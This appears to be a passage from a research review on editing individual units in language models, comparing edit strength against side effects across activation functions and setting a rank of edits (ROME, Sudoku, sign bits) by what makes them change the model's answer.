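A detector that is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and no penalty. But a dead detector, which is always 0, has no penalty either. When the penalty was too strong, training produced dead detectors, so Oskin added a second term that requires a minimum variance. In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the MLP detectors responded selectively to their input.

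### Why edit strength and side effects belong together

Oskin edits a unit by adding the embedding of a target token, multiplied by a strength β, to the vector that the unit writes into the residual stream. He measures success as the average rise in the target's logit where the unit is active. He measures side effects where the unit is inactive, as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

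A large enough β should make the target dominate the prediction wherever the unit is active, while an edit with β close to zero looks harmless because it hardly changes anything. Oskin therefore compares side effects at strengths that produce the same rise in the target's logit. Suppose one edit raises the logit by 1 with side effects of 0.01, and another raises it by 0.1 with side effects of 0.002. The second edit's side effects are one-fifth as large, but if both effects grow in proportion to strength, it would need ten times the strength to match the first edit's rise. Its side effects would then be 0.02, twice those of the first.

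At a rise of 2, editing units in the July model caused smaller side effects than editing conventional ones, by a factor of only 1.4 in the first three layers but 184 in layers 6 to 8 and 52 in layers 9 to 11. Part of this follows from the design, because changing the vector a unit writes can have almost no immediate effect on inputs where the unit's output is almost exactly zero. Counting all positions, including those where the edit should act, the total change was 0.019 for the legible units and 0.026 for the conventional ones, so the legible units mainly confined the change to fewer positions.

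Units whose output a lens could translate into a recognisable word tended to have larger side effects, so being able to name what a unit writes did not help in choosing which units to edit. Ablation was also a poor guide. Removing any single unit of the A·B type barely changed the loss, although removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. A unit whose removal barely changes the loss may still be a good place to insert a new effect.

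The September paper repeats the comparison with several newly trained models. Its other designs use activation functions that never decrease as their input rises, unlike GELU, the conventional choice.

| Type of unit | Largest rise in the target's logit | Side effects at a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 3.3 to 3.9 | 0.023 to 0.085 |
| Sigmoid | 6.3 to 8.4 | 0.006 to 0.041 |
| Softplus | 8.7 to 9.3 | 0.003 to 0.006 |
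| Pairs of detectors | 10.1 to 14.3 | 0.003 to 0.005 |

These figures come from two or three training runs per design, and the alternative models also differed in how their attention heads carry information. The figures qualify Oskin's remark that any edit will take effect if it is strong enough, because in the GELU units the target's logit peaked at the second of four edit strengths and then fell, while the side effects kept growing.

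Legible units were also worse at learning a new association. In the conventional model, Oskin took a unit that was almost never active, set its input weights to respond to one token, and made it promote another token. Where the first token occurred, the second rose from rank 578 to rank 1. Elsewhere its rank barely changed, from 778 to 782, and the loss on ordinary text increased by only 0.25%. When the edit was 16 times as strong, the association was no stronger, but the loss rose by 50%.

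The example is better than the typical result. An edit passed Oskin's full test only if the new token reached the top ten in the right places, did not rise elsewhere, and the loss rose by less than 10 per cent. About a third of the edits to single units passed, but none did in the models with other types of unit. A sigmoid unit outputs ½ when its input is zero, so it is always active and promotes the new token everywhere. Giving the unit a threshold and subtracting its constant output through other units raised the success rate in these models to between 27 and 36 per cent. The conventional model reached 75 per cent with a threshold alone.

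### What separates the edits that work?

Comparing these cases on three points suggests some answers. These are inferences from the experimental setups, because no experiment varied all three points.

| Edit | Does the answer depend on the component? | Is there another source? | Did training reward edited values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME in GPT-J | Often not before the edit | Yes, other layers | No |
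| Sudoku directions | Probably | Yes, the digits in the prompt | No |
| Facts in Niu's memory | Mostly | Partly, the backbone | No |
| Two-step answers without memory | Probably not on the edited fact | Probably, memorised answers | No |
| Single legible units | Hardly | Yes, the rest of the model | No |
| Xun's sign bits | Unknown | Probably, the prompt | No |

Training did not reward the model for using edited values in any of these cases, so such a reward can't be necessary for edits to change the answer. It may still help when a competing route to the output is strong, as intervention-aware training did in concept bottleneck models with a large residual.

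An edit can also change the answer when the model has another source for it. The Sudoku model could have reread the original digits from the prompt, and GPT-J still had the old fact in other layers. The edit works if it outweighs the other source at the point where the model combines them. ROME and Oskin can adjust their edits until this happens, but flipping a sign bit makes a change of fixed size.

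How much the unedited answer depends on a component is also a poor guide to whether editing it will work, since ROME and Oskin's edits can succeed in places that the model hardly needs. But the edited content has to reach something that uses it. Oskin tested this by writing a random direction into the stream at layer 8. Alone, it improved an unrelated token's rank by a factor of only 1.1. He then added a unit at layer 10 that responded to the direction by promoting that token. The unit had no effect without the written direction, but together they improved the rank by a factor of 3.5.

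A changed answer is also weaker evidence if the experimenter tuned the edit to produce it. ROME searches for a value that gives the new answer, and Niu strengthened each edit until the direct answer changed. Success on the direct question was therefore nearly built into these experiments, as it was for Xun's parameter edits at the trained point. The two-step answers in Niu's models and the new moves in Sudoku are stronger evidence, because nobody adjusted the edits to produce them. Xun's sign flips were also a harder test, because he changed the stored meaning and the model had to compute the consequences.
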